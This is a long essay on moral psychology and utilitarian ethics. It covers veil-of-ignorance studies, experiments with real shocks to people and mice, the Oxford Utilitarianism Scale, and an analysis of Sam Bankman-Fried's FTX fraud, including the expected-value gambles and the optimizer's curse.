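Veil-of-ignorance reasoning does seem to remove bias in one case. In *Veil-of-Ignorance Reasoning Mitigates Self-Serving Bias*, Huang, Bernhard and colleagues reported two studies run during the pandemic, with 414 and 1,276 participants. They asked who should get a hospital's last ventilator, a 65-year-old who arrived first or a 25-year-old who arrived moments later. Either would live to 80 if saved. Older participants tended to oppose giving it to the younger patient, but those who first imagined an even chance of being either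 patient came to favour the younger one. Their earlier view had matched their own interests, so it is reasonable to call the change an improvement.

Nobody who reads about the footbridge has anything to gain from the answer, so there is no selfishness for the veil to correct. A utilitarian could say that it corrects a different bias, towards the man we picture standing beside us and away from five strangers down the line. That may be part of what happens. But the exercise also replaces the original question with one that has a utilitarian answer built in. If you have an equal chance of being any of *n* people, then

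your expected well-being = (w₁ + w₂ + … + wₙ) ÷ *n*

where w₁ is the first person's well-being, and so on. Whatever makes the total as large as possible also makes your own prospects as good as possible. The economist John Harsanyi used this in the 1950s to argue for utilitarianism. Rawls rejected the equal odds, and his veil hides the probabilities altogether. He thought that people behind it would protect whoever ends up worst off. Dolan (2023), in *DeepMind scientists demonstrate the value of using the “veil of ignorance”*, reports an experiment in which people choosing principles for an AI system did favour helping the least advantaged, so even in practice the veil does not always lead to the greatest total.

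Behind the veil of ignorance, equal odds of being any of the six people turn a conflict between them into a gamble for one person. Someone who accepts a bet and loses has nobody to blame, but the man on the footbridge never accepted a bet and was never at risk of being on the track. His complaint is that somebody else decided to sacrifice his life, and imagining being each of the six in turn leaves that complaint out. The surgeon's healthy patient could make the same complaint, though behind the veil he too has a five in six chance of living if she operates.

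## Real electric shocks: what answers to dilemmas measure

Almost all the evidence about the footbridge dilemma comes from people who know that nobody will die whatever they answer. A few psychologists have studied what people do when they believe somebody will really get hurt. Others have asked whether people who approve of sacrificing one person to save several share the rest of a utilitarian's values.

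### Two people or one

Dries Bostyn and colleagues gave 794 people a real choice of this kind in two studies, published as *Beyond Hypothetical Trolleys* (2025). Participants first answered imaginary dilemmas, including a trolley case and one about a general who could bomb a terrorist hideout near a kindergarten. Two weeks later they came to a laboratory where three people sat with electrodes on their wrists. Two of them would get a painful but safe electric shock unless the participant redirected it to the third. As Bostyn explains in *What a real-life ‘trolley problem’ reveals about morality*, redirecting the shock required walking up to the third person, looking them in the eye and pressing a button on their shoulder.

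People's answers to imaginary dilemmas only moderately predicted their real choices. The first study varied whether participants could redirect the shock from a distance or had to do it close up, and the second varied the mix of men and women in the chairs. Neither change made a significant difference.

Distance has mattered in some imaginary cases. Kara-Yakoubian (2026), in *Physical distance shapes moral choices in sacrificial dilemmas*, reports two computer experiments by Federica Alfeo and colleagues. In the second, the 46 participants could kill the victim only by pulling a lever, and they were less willing to do it when he appeared closer. The sample was small, and Greene's trapdoor experiments had found almost no effect of distance. In the shock studies, pressing a button on someone's shoulder is not what hurts them, so those studies don't show that pushing is no worse than using a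 switch.

After watching the volunteers receive the shocks, each participant faced the same choice again. About a third switched, mostly to spread the pain more evenly. The possible results over both rounds are:

| First choice | Second choice | Shocks to each of the pair | Shocks to the third person | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Redirect | Redirect | 0 | 2 | 2 |
| Redirect | Do nothing | 1 | 1 | 3 |
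| Do nothing | Redirect | 1 | 1 | 3 |
| Do nothing | Do nothing | 2 | 0 | 4 |

A participant who wants everyone to get one shock will redirect the second shock if she didn't redirect the first, but not if she did. An experimenter who saw only the second round would call her a utilitarian if she redirected and a rule-follower if she didn't, although her reason is the same. She might even be a utilitarian when she stops redirecting. If a second shock is more than twice as bad as a first, giving one person two shocks is worse than giving three people one each.

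Bostyn says that the first decision did not help to predict the second. Two-thirds of people made the same choice twice, but that can happen by chance if one option is much more popular. If 79% of people chose it each time, regardless of what they had done before, 0.79² + 0.21² = 67% would repeat their choice.

Some participants gave the reasons philosophers would expect: it is better for one person to suffer than two, or they would not actively hurt anyone. Others didn't want to be responsible for choosing a victim. One said that fate had decided who sat where. Another left the shock with the pair because they had each other, whereas the third person was already unlucky enough to be sitting alone. That reason is about well-being, though most researchers would classify the choice as a refusal to harm. If a shock hurts less than half as much in company, a utilitarian should leave it with the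 pair too.

The volunteers had agreed to take part, which makes this a gentler test than the footbridge case. Bostyn had once argued that human volunteers would spoil such an experiment, because the victim in a trolley case has not consented, so his first attempt used mice.

### Mice and orphans' meals

Bostyn et al. (2018), in *Of Mice, Men, and Trolleys*, showed 192 Belgian students two cages wired to a shock machine, one holding five mice and the other holding one. When a 20-second timer ran out, the five would get a very painful but non-lethal shock, unless the student pressed a button to send it to the single mouse. The machine never delivered shocks, but the students learned this only afterwards. Another 83 students read about the same situation and said what they would do.

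Gold, Colman and Pulford had published a comparable study in 2014, with children in a Ugandan orphanage as the victims. Five children were about to lose a meal, and participants could click a switch so that one other child lost a meal instead. Colman, Gold and Pulford, in *Comparing Hypothetical and Real-Life Trolley Problems*, set their results against those from the mice:

| Victims and participants | Intervened when the choice was real | Said they would intervene |
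|---|---|---|
| Mice, Belgian students | 84% | 66% |
| Orphans, British participants | 80% | 91% |
| Orphans, Chinese participants | 49% | 73% |

With the mice, people were more willing to make the sacrifice than they expected, but with the orphans they were less willing. So people don't consistently become more utilitarian, or less, when a choice is real.

Colman and his co-authors suggest that calm people are bad at predicting how they will act under stress, and that they overestimate how unpleasant a bad feeling will be. The students who only imagined the mice may have expected pressing the button to feel worse than it does. This doesn't explain the orphans, where the error went the other way. People may treat children differently from mice, or lost meals differently from pain. The meals already belonged to particular children, and taking one away may seem more unfair when the child is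 real.

The students may also not have believed that the shocks were real. On average, they put the chance that the shocks were fake at 55%. Only 12 were certain of it, and excluding them did not change the results, but a student who half suspects a trick is in a different position from one who is sure that an animal will suffer. Colman and colleagues object to the deception partly for this reason. Still, most students said that the decision made them very uncomfortable.

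Bostyn et al. drew a stronger conclusion from another result. The students who faced the real cages had answered ten imaginary dilemmas a week or two earlier, and those answers did not significantly predict whether they pressed the button. Among the students who only imagined the mice, answers to the same dilemmas did predict what they said they would do. The odds ratio, which is 1 when there is no link, was 2.14 for the imaginary mice and 1.35 for the real ones.

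This experiment is weak evidence that imaginary answers are useless. Only about 30 of the 192 students did not press the button, so there were few refusals to predict, and both estimates are so imprecise that the difference between them could easily be due to chance. The researchers calculated that their data favoured no link by more than five to one, but that figure depends on how strong a link one expected beforehand. Even here, students whose earlier answers were more utilitarian pressed the button sooner and felt less doubt about it. The later, larger studies with human volunteers did find a link.

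Dickinson (2026), in *Consequential Ethical Dilemmas*, found a link between imaginary and real choices after a much longer gap. He went back to 301 people who had answered imaginary trolley dilemmas four or five years earlier and gave them a version in which the trolley destroyed other participants' one-dollar bonuses. People who had consistently chosen the fewest deaths were 13 percentage points more likely than others to consistently choose the fewest lost bonuses. The stakes were tiny, but a link that lasts for years suggests that the imaginary answers reflect something fairly stable.

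Even if people don't always act on their moral judgments, those judgments are not worthless. Smart, for example, admitted that he would probably have kept the desert-island promise that he thought should be broken. In *Overlooked Evidence and a Misunderstanding of What Trolley Dilemmas Do Best*, Plunkett and Greene (2019) replied to the mouse study that trolley cases are interesting because of the contrast between them. The researchers who ran the orphan experiment had already tested that contrast in 2015, with a version in which participants saved the five by dragging the single child's photograph into the path of the threat. Fewer people thought this was permissible than thought clicking the switch was. The researchers found no significant difference in what people actually did, but dragging a photograph is very different from pushing a man off a bridge.

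Bialek (2019) points out that most of us will hardly ever have to make such a decision, but we judge other people's decisions all the time. If so, imaginary dilemmas resemble the moral judgments we make most often.

### Accepting a sacrifice and caring about everyone

Suppose a woman sincerely says that she would push the man off the footbridge. Guy Kahane thinks her answer is very weak evidence of a utilitarian outlook. In *Sidetracked by trolleys* (2015), he argues that she may just be following commonsense morality, which already favours saving more people and allows exceptions to its rules when enough is at stake. She may think that saving five lives justifies such an exception.

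She has also rejected only one rule, or one application of it. Almost everyone rejects some moral rules. Libertarians reject certain rules about sharing wealth, and socialists reject certain rules about property, but that doesn't make either group utilitarian. Utilitarians reject every rule that stands in the way of the greatest total well-being, because they give equal weight to everybody's good. Egoists reject most of the same rules because they give weight only to their own good.

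Some dilemmas can't distinguish utilitarian from selfish motives. In the crying baby dilemma, smothering the baby saves the parent as well as the other villagers, so a selfish person would also approve. People are more willing to accept a killing when it would also save their own lives. Everett and Kahane add that people's answers depend heavily on whether the victims belong to their own group, which should not matter to a utilitarian.

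People with more psychopathic traits, such as callousness and a readiness to exploit others, tend to give more utilitarian answers to sacrificial dilemmas. Daniel Bartels and David Pizarro reported this in 2011, and others have repeatedly found the same. Psychologists measure these traits in the general population with questionnaires, so a high score does not mean that someone is a psychopath. Among the students in the mouse study the correlation was a modest 0.24, about the same as the correlation between utilitarian answers and enjoying difficult thinking, 0.23.

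However, the students' psychopathic traits did not predict whether they pressed the real button. Bostyn et al. took this to mean that those who pressed it were genuinely concerned for the greater good, but a missing correlation in a group with so few refusals doesn't show anyone's motive. Dickinson got a similar result with money, though. People who scored high on a combined measure of psychopathy and three other traits, including sadism, were no more likely to destroy bonuses needlessly.

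### The Oxford Utilitarianism Scale

If accepting a sacrifice and caring about everyone are different, researchers need to measure them separately. *Beyond Sacrificial Harm* (Kahane, Everett and five colleagues, 2018) introduced a questionnaire for this, the Oxford Utilitarianism Scale. People rate how much they agree with each of its nine statements, from 1 to 7.

Four of the statements measure instrumental harm, a willingness to hurt some people for a greater good. One is that torturing an innocent person is permissible if necessary to stop a bomb that would kill hundreds. Another is that a short period of political oppression is justified if nothing else will secure people's happiness.

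The other five measure impartial beneficence, a concern for everyone's well-being that gives no priority to oneself or one's own circle. One is that we should feel obliged to give a kidney to someone who needs it, since we can live healthily with only one. Another is that it is wrong to keep money we don't really need when it could do a great deal of good elsewhere. This fits Singer's view, but somebody could agree with it while believing that torture is always wrong.

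Among ordinary people, the two sets of answers were largely independent. People with more empathic concern, or a stronger sense of belonging to humanity as a whole, scored higher on impartial beneficence and lower on instrumental harm. People with stronger psychopathic traits scored higher on instrumental harm. Religious people tended to score higher on impartial beneficence, which is hard to reconcile with the view that the whole utilitarian outlook comes from overcoming traditional morality.

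The two dimensions did correlate in a sample of moral philosophers, as one would expect of people who have studied a theory that requires both. This may explain why researchers with philosophical training took one as a sign of the other. Utilitarians don't think like psychopaths, as the taunt has it, because a convinced utilitarian would score high on both dimensions, while a callous person has no reason to offer anyone a kidney.

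Everett and Kahane describe evidence that intuition and deliberation also affect the two attitudes differently. People prompted to rely on intuition accepted sacrificing others less often, as Greene's theory predicts, but their views about self-sacrifice and helping strangers did not change in the same way. In another study, people prompted to deliberate favoured humans over animals more than those prompted to think emotionally, so deliberation was associated with less impartiality.

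### Conway's reply

Paul Conway and three colleagues, including Greene, replied to Kahane's group in 2018. They used process dissociation to measure concern for outcomes separately from objection to harm. People with more psychopathic traits objected less to harm but, like Carl in the earlier example, did not show more concern for outcomes. Other people accepted sacrifices because they cared about the lives that would be saved, and concern for outcomes correlated with other signs of taking morality seriously.

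This is a good answer to the charge that utilitarian judgments merely reflect callousness, and it doesn't depend on the method's exact numbers. A correlation between these judgments and psychopathic traits across a group doesn't show why any one person approved of a killing.

It is a weaker answer to Kahane's other point. People who scored higher on the separate measure of concern for outcomes were no more inclined to think that rich people should do more for the poor, or that we must protect future generations from climate change, and were sometimes less so. Conway's group accepted this and said the measure tracked "local minimization of harm rather than a global pursuit of the greater good". Ross, who was not a utilitarian, would also want to minimise the harm in front of him, other things being equal.

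Greene's side can reply that a dilemma is meant to reveal how a kind of judgment works, whatever else the person believes. That is reasonable for someone studying only the footbridge case, but it doesn't justify calling people utilitarians because of their answers. The economists Bénabou, Falk and Henkel (2024), in *Ends versus Means*, looked for utilitarians using a trolley dilemma with real stakes and several other games in which a better outcome required breaking a moral rule. They found no stable types, and people's choices in the trolley dilemma did not predict their choices in the other games.

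## Sam Bankman-Fried and FTX: utilitarian calculation in practice

Sam Bankman-Fried called himself a utilitarian, and at the height of his success he controlled billions of dollars that belonged to other people. His cryptocurrency exchange, FTX, collapsed in November 2022 because he had secretly spent much of its customers' deposits. No experimenter could offer anyone a choice with stakes this high, but the case is hard to interpret because we have to infer his motives.

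### What happened

Bankman-Fried defended utilitarianism on a blog while a student at MIT. In 2012 he had lunch with William MacAskill, a philosopher who had helped found effective altruism, a movement whose members try to find out how to do the most good with their money and time. MacAskill told him about earning to give, which means taking a highly paid job to donate much of the pay. Anyone who accepts Singer's duty to give can see the appeal, since a trader can pay for far more mosquito nets than a charity worker can hand out. Bankman-Fried became a trader, then started the trading firm Alameda Research in 2017 and FTX in 2019. He said he would give away almost everything he made.

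FTX told customers that their deposits remained theirs. But Alameda had a secret exemption that let it take out far more than it had put in. When cryptocurrency prices fell in 2022 and lenders wanted their loans back, Alameda repaid them with customers' deposits. In early November a news site revealed that much of Alameda's wealth consisted of a digital token that FTX had created. Customers rushed to withdraw their money, FTX could not pay them, and it filed for bankruptcy on 11 November.

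A jury convicted Bankman-Fried of fraud and conspiracy in 2023, and Judge Lewis Kaplan sentenced him to 25 years in prison. Kaplan said customers had lost about $8 billion, investors $1.7 billion and lenders $1.3 billion, according to Neumeister's *Appeals court upholds FTX co-founder Sam Bankman-Fried's fraud conviction* (2026). On 12 June 2026 a federal appeals court upheld the conviction. It said he had used FTX as his "own personal piggy bank", spending customers' money on property, political contributions and investments. He had applied for a presidential pardon that week, ABC News' *Sam Bankman-Fried loses appeal of fraud conviction in FTX case* (2026) reports. In September he asked the US Supreme Court to review the conviction and an $11 billion forfeiture order, according to Law360's *Bankman-Fried Asks Justices To Review His Fraud Conviction*.

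The bankruptcy lawyers eventually recovered enough to repay most customers what their holdings had been worth in November 2022. Kaplan refused to give Bankman-Fried credit for the prospect of repayment. A utilitarian who judges decisions by their expected results should agree, because a reckless decision is still a bad one if it happens to turn out well.

### Betting the world at 51%

In March 2022 the economist Tyler Cowen interviewed Bankman-Fried on his podcast and described an imaginary game with a 51% chance of creating a second Earth somewhere else and a 49% chance that everything disappears. Cowen asked whether he would play, and whether he would keep playing, double or nothing. Bankman-Fried was willing to play, setting aside some reservations, such as that a second Earth adds less if people would have settled that planet anyway. When Cowen suggested that he would gamble everyone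 out of existence, he replied that he might instead gamble his way to an enormously valuable existence.

If one Earth has a value of 1, then after *n* rounds

expected value = 0.51ⁿ × 2ⁿ = 1.02ⁿ

| Rounds | Earths if you win every time | Chance that anything is left | Expected value |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | 51% | 1.02 |
| 2 | 4 | 26% | 1.04 |
| 5 | 32 | 3.5% | 1.10 |
| 10 | 1,024 | 0.12% | 1.22 |
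| 100 | about 1.3 × 10³⁰ | about 6 in 10³⁰ | 7.24 |

The expected value keeps rising because each round doubles the prize but cuts the chance of still having it by slightly less than half. After ten rounds, the expected value is 22% higher than at the start, but in about 839 cases out of 840 nothing is left.

Someone who plans to stop after ten rounds will find the eleventh worth playing for the same reason as the first. If she judges each round by its expected value, she will never have a reason to stop, and a player who never stops is certain to lose everything.

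When the stakes are money, a utilitarian can refuse the first round, because the calculation 0.51 × 2 = 1.02 is right only if twice as much money does twice as much good. The best charities need only so much, so later donations have to go to less effective ones. If doubling the money does only 90% more good, a round is worth 0.51 × 1.90 = 0.97, compared with 1 for keeping what you have. The bet is bad whenever doubling the money does less than about 96% more good.

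Bankman-Fried had considered this in a series of tweets in December 2020. He said that each extra dollar mattered almost as much to him as the last, and that he would therefore bet more than the Kelly criterion recommends. The criterion, which is the standard advice for gamblers, is to stake whatever share of your money makes it grow fastest in the long run. For Cowen's odds, that share is 2%. Someone who stakes 2% of her money each time will typically have about 1.22 times as much after 1,000 rounds. That equals the expected value of staking everything ten times, and she runs almost no risk of ruin.

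Ignoring risk makes more sense for small donors. If 1,000 donors each stake their whole donation on a separate double-or-nothing bet with a 51% chance of winning, about 510 will win, and the charities will almost certainly receive between 0.95 and 1.09 times the original total. But when one billionaire provides a large share of a cause's money, other donors' wins can't make up for his losses. Bankman-Fried was in that position by 2022, because many projects had planned their budgets around his grants.

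These replies don't work for Cowen's original question, because the people on a second Earth would enjoy their lives as much as we do. A utilitarian who cares about average rather than total happiness can refuse the gamble, since a second Earth like ours would leave the average unchanged. Others can accept the utilitarian ranking of outcomes without ranking gambles by their expected totals, and can give extra weight to avoiding the worst outcomes. They will then sometimes choose an option that saves fewer people on average, but most people would probably accept that to avoid a 49% chance of destroying the world.

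### Did utilitarianism lead him to fraud?

The case for blaming his philosophy depends mostly on Caroline Ellison, his former girlfriend, who ran Alameda and testified against him after pleading guilty. She said Bankman-Fried believed that attempts to justify rules such as "don't lie" and "don't steal" within utilitarianism didn't work, and that the only rule that mattered was to do whatever produced the most utility. She also said he would be willing to flip a coin that would destroy the world on tails, as long as heads would make it more than twice as good. Émile Torres (2026), in *Anthropic's IPO and Why You Don't Hate Effective Altruism Enough*, goes further, saying that effective altruism "produced" him.

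Others think Bankman-Fried used talk of ethics to cover up ordinary wrongdoing. A few days after the bankruptcy, the journalist Kelsey Piper asked him, in private messages that she then published, whether the ethics was mostly a front. He said that a lot of it was. He later said he had meant the things companies do to look good, not his giving. The luxury property in the Bahamas is also hard to explain as charity. Bernard Madoff stole billions from his clients without a philosophical justification, and frauds often grow when people hide losses in the hope of winning the money back.

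His utilitarianism was probably sincere, at least at first, because he was defending it years before he had a fortune or a reputation to protect. Ellison had reason to please the prosecutors, but her account of his attitude to risk matches what he had told Cowen in public, so his views probably made him more willing to risk everything. There is much weaker evidence that he took the deposits because he had calculated that this would do the most good. At his trial he denied stealing and blamed mistakes, so he never offered the greater good as a defence, and the jury didn't have to decide what he hoped to achieve. Nobody can know whether he would have done the same if he hadn't been a utilitarian.

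He may also have had both motives. Someone who badly wants to save his company can use a theory that allows exceptions to persuade himself that his case is one of them. He would then sincerely believe in the greater good, but self-interest would have made the argument seem convincing.

### Why a calculation in favour of fraud is probably wrong

If an executive really wants the best outcome and calculates that he should use his customers' money, he has at least three reasons to distrust the calculation.

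He is likely to make mistakes in his own favour. The plan saves his company and his reputation as well as the charities he supports, so he will be quick to accept reasons for it and slow to look for reasons against it.

He will also miss some of the harm. Bankman-Fried harmed more than his customers. Charities lost grants they had been counting on, and donors had a new reason to be suspicious of people who say they want to do the most good.

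The third reason, which James Smith and Robert Winkler named the optimizer's curse in 2006, applies even to someone who is unbiased. If you estimate the value of several options and choose the one that looks best, you will tend to choose one you have overestimated, because overestimating an option makes it look better.

The executive might compare ten plans for rescuing his firm, none of which would do any good. Nine are honest, and his estimates of their value have random errors with a standard deviation of 1 unit. The tenth is secret, and its results depend on whether lenders panic or an employee talks, so the standard deviation of his error is 10 units. The secret plan will look like the best of the ten about 44% of the time, and when it does, he will overestimate its value by about 9 units on average. Comparing the plans carefully would therefore bias him towards fraud in this example,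 simply because its results are the hardest to predict.

He can correct for this by asking how similar plans usually turn out:

corrected value = usual value + *r* × (calculated value − usual value)

Here *r* is a number between 0 and 1 that measures how reliable his calculations are. Suppose frauds like his usually do 50 units of harm, his calculation shows a gain of 30, and *r* is 0.2. The corrected value is −50 + 0.2 × (30 + 50) = −34. The calculation should make him slightly less pessimistic about this fraud than about an average one, but he still shouldn't go ahead.

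### Naive and prudent utilitarians

Richard Yetter Chappell's *Naïve vs Prudent Utilitarianism* (2022), published on the day FTX filed for bankruptcy, defends utilitarianism by distinguishing two kinds of utilitarian. A naive utilitarian breaks a rule whenever they roughly calculate that doing so will have good results. A prudent utilitarian has the same goal but allows for such calculations usually being wrong. Chappell compares them to two archers on a windy day. The naive archer aims straight at the target and misses, while the better one, who is still trying to hit the target, appears to aim to the side and hits it.

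Chappell quoted the philosopher J. L. Mackie's list of reasons why utilitarians advise against constant calculation, which includes lack of time and information, bias, weak will, and the danger that other people will copy a justified exception where it isn't justified. Chappell added that rule-breaking damages utilitarianism's reputation, which matters if each person who follows the theory competently could save many lives. He concluded that violating people's rights almost always has negative expected value, and that a prudent utilitarian normally won't consider it, just as a good driver doesn't consider swerving into oncoming traffic.

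This follows Hare's case for firm rules and, like Hare's theory, it remains a form of act utilitarianism.

MacAskill said much the same in public that day. He wrote on Twitter that if Bankman-Fried had misused customers' money, he had abandoned the principles of effective altruism, which had long stressed honesty and respect for commonsense moral constraints. He pointed to his book *What We Owe the Future* (2022), which warns that naive calculations in favour of doing harm are almost never correct in practice. The book also gives a non-utilitarian reason against doing harm, which is that it may be wrong even when it brings about the best outcome. In interviews in 2024, MacAskill doubted that the fraud resulted from careful calculation. He cited research on white-collar criminals, most of whom seem not to have weighed the costs and benefits of what they did.

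A reader of Chappell's essay quoted a post from the academic blog Crooked Timber that criticized MacAskill for blaming Bankman-Fried's lack of integrity rather than the theory. The post also complained that utilitarians never systematically examine what went wrong when their theory is implicated in a disaster. Chappell replied that he was discussing what the theory justifies, while the post was about how people misuse it. That distinction is fair, but utilitarians have less right to use it than other people do, because by their own standards, they have a reason not to teach a theory if teaching it regularly leads people to misuse it. The FTX case alone doesn't show that this happens regularly with utilitarianism.

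Another reader raised a more basic problem, suggesting that even a prudent utilitarian might steal to pay for AI safety research if they believed it could prevent human extinction, because the stakes are so large. Suppose the theft would do as much harm as a million deaths, and might prevent the deaths of all eight billion people alive today. The theft is then worth committing if its chance of success is more than 1 in 8,000. Nobody can reliably tell a chance of 1 in 8,000 from one of 1 in 8 million, so whether the theft is right depends on a probability that the thief has more or less made up.

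Chappell had rightly said in the essay that moderate deontologists also allow exceptions in extreme cases. They too have to guess the probabilities when extinction is the threat, because they think a constraint can be overridden when enough is at stake. But they don't have to guess in ordinary cases. They can call a theft wrong even if it would do slightly more good than harm, whereas the prudent utilitarian can say only that a calculation that favors the theft is probably mistaken.

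The prudent utilitarian's best reply is to estimate how fraud for a cause usually turns out, which is easier than predicting the effects of one theft. She may have no idea whether this particular theft would prevent a disaster, but many people have thought that their cause justified fraud, and she can see that it usually turned out badly. A policy of never acting on such calculations is therefore much easier to defend than any one exception.

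An argument on the economics website Econlib concerns a parent who decides to steal her child's money to promote the overall good. Its target is utilitarians who accept that such a theft could sometimes be right, not those who agree with ordinary morality in practice. According to the argument, most people can't accept that they should even aspire to behave like this. Prudence doesn't answer the objection, because a prudent utilitarian refuses to steal only while she doubts that it would work. FTX's customers might likewise object that the money was theirs, whatever the odds of success.

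### The argument returns in 2026

Effective altruists had influenced many of the people who work on AI, and in September 2026 the debate about regulating AI brought the movement back into the news. In *The problem(s) with utilitarianism*, the economist Noah Smith (2026) cited hostile articles in the *Washington Post*, *Compact* and the *Free Press*. In the *Free Press* article, *The Dangerous Ideology Behind the AI Warnings*, Shyam Sankar (2026) described effective altruism as a utilitarian philosophy that ranks all needs by "a common calculus", and complained that it leads people to ask why their own country, species or children should come first.

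Sankar objects to impartiality, the part of utilitarianism associated with Godwin, rather than to the part that would excuse fraud. Kahane and Everett found that ordinary people's attitudes to these two parts are largely independent. A donor can care about strangers, or even shrimp, as much as Sankar fears and still think it wrong to steal. MacAskill, Meissner and Chappell also think that utilitarianism differs from common sense mainly in how much good we should do, and how efficiently.

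Smith was more sympathetic. He said that economists learn a kind of utilitarianism from the start, because they aim to give people what they want. He thought it made a good case for redistribution. Elon Musk wouldn't notice losing a billion dollars, but that money could give 10,000 people a life-changing $100,000 each. Smith thought the trouble starts when people push the principle further. Bentham's Bulldog had just argued in a blog post that insects matter more than people, and many readers had mocked it. The argument adds up small amounts of well-being across an enormous number of creatures, much as Yudkowsky did with dust specks.

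Smith also asked how utilitarians should count death. If a dead person has zero utility, Cowen's game is worth playing at 51%. If death has infinitely negative utility, no chance of utopia could justify the slightest risk of extinction. Smith thought the risk we should accept from AI depends heavily on how much we value survival. Neither extreme is believable, since people who accept the first would risk everyone's lives at barely better than even odds, and people who accept the second couldn't justify even the small risk of crossing a road. A utilitarian needs a value in between, but nothing in utilitarianism determines what it should be.

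Bryan Caplan criticised effective altruists' judgment more than their principles. Walter Veit's *Bryan Caplan vs Effective Altruism* (2026) quotes him praising their work against malaria but calling them "sadly short on common sense". He thinks their efforts to restrict AI will probably do more harm than all their earlier charity did good. Like them, Caplan is comparing totals, but he reaches the opposite conclusion because he expects more benefit and less danger from AI than they do. Veit defended the movement and invited Caplan to a debate. His subtitle contrasted "pseudo-philosophy" with arguments, reasons and evidence, but common sense like Caplan's can be evidence if it reflects experience of how ambitious plans usually go wrong.

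In *The critics of the effective altruism movement don't understand it*, Peter Singer (2026) responded to critics that donors had directed $1.4 billion to charities that should save over 340,000 lives, or about $4,100 per life. These figures are good evidence that the movement has achieved something. They don't resolve the worry about Bankman-Fried, because donors can pay for mosquito nets without believing that a good cause could ever justify stealing the money.
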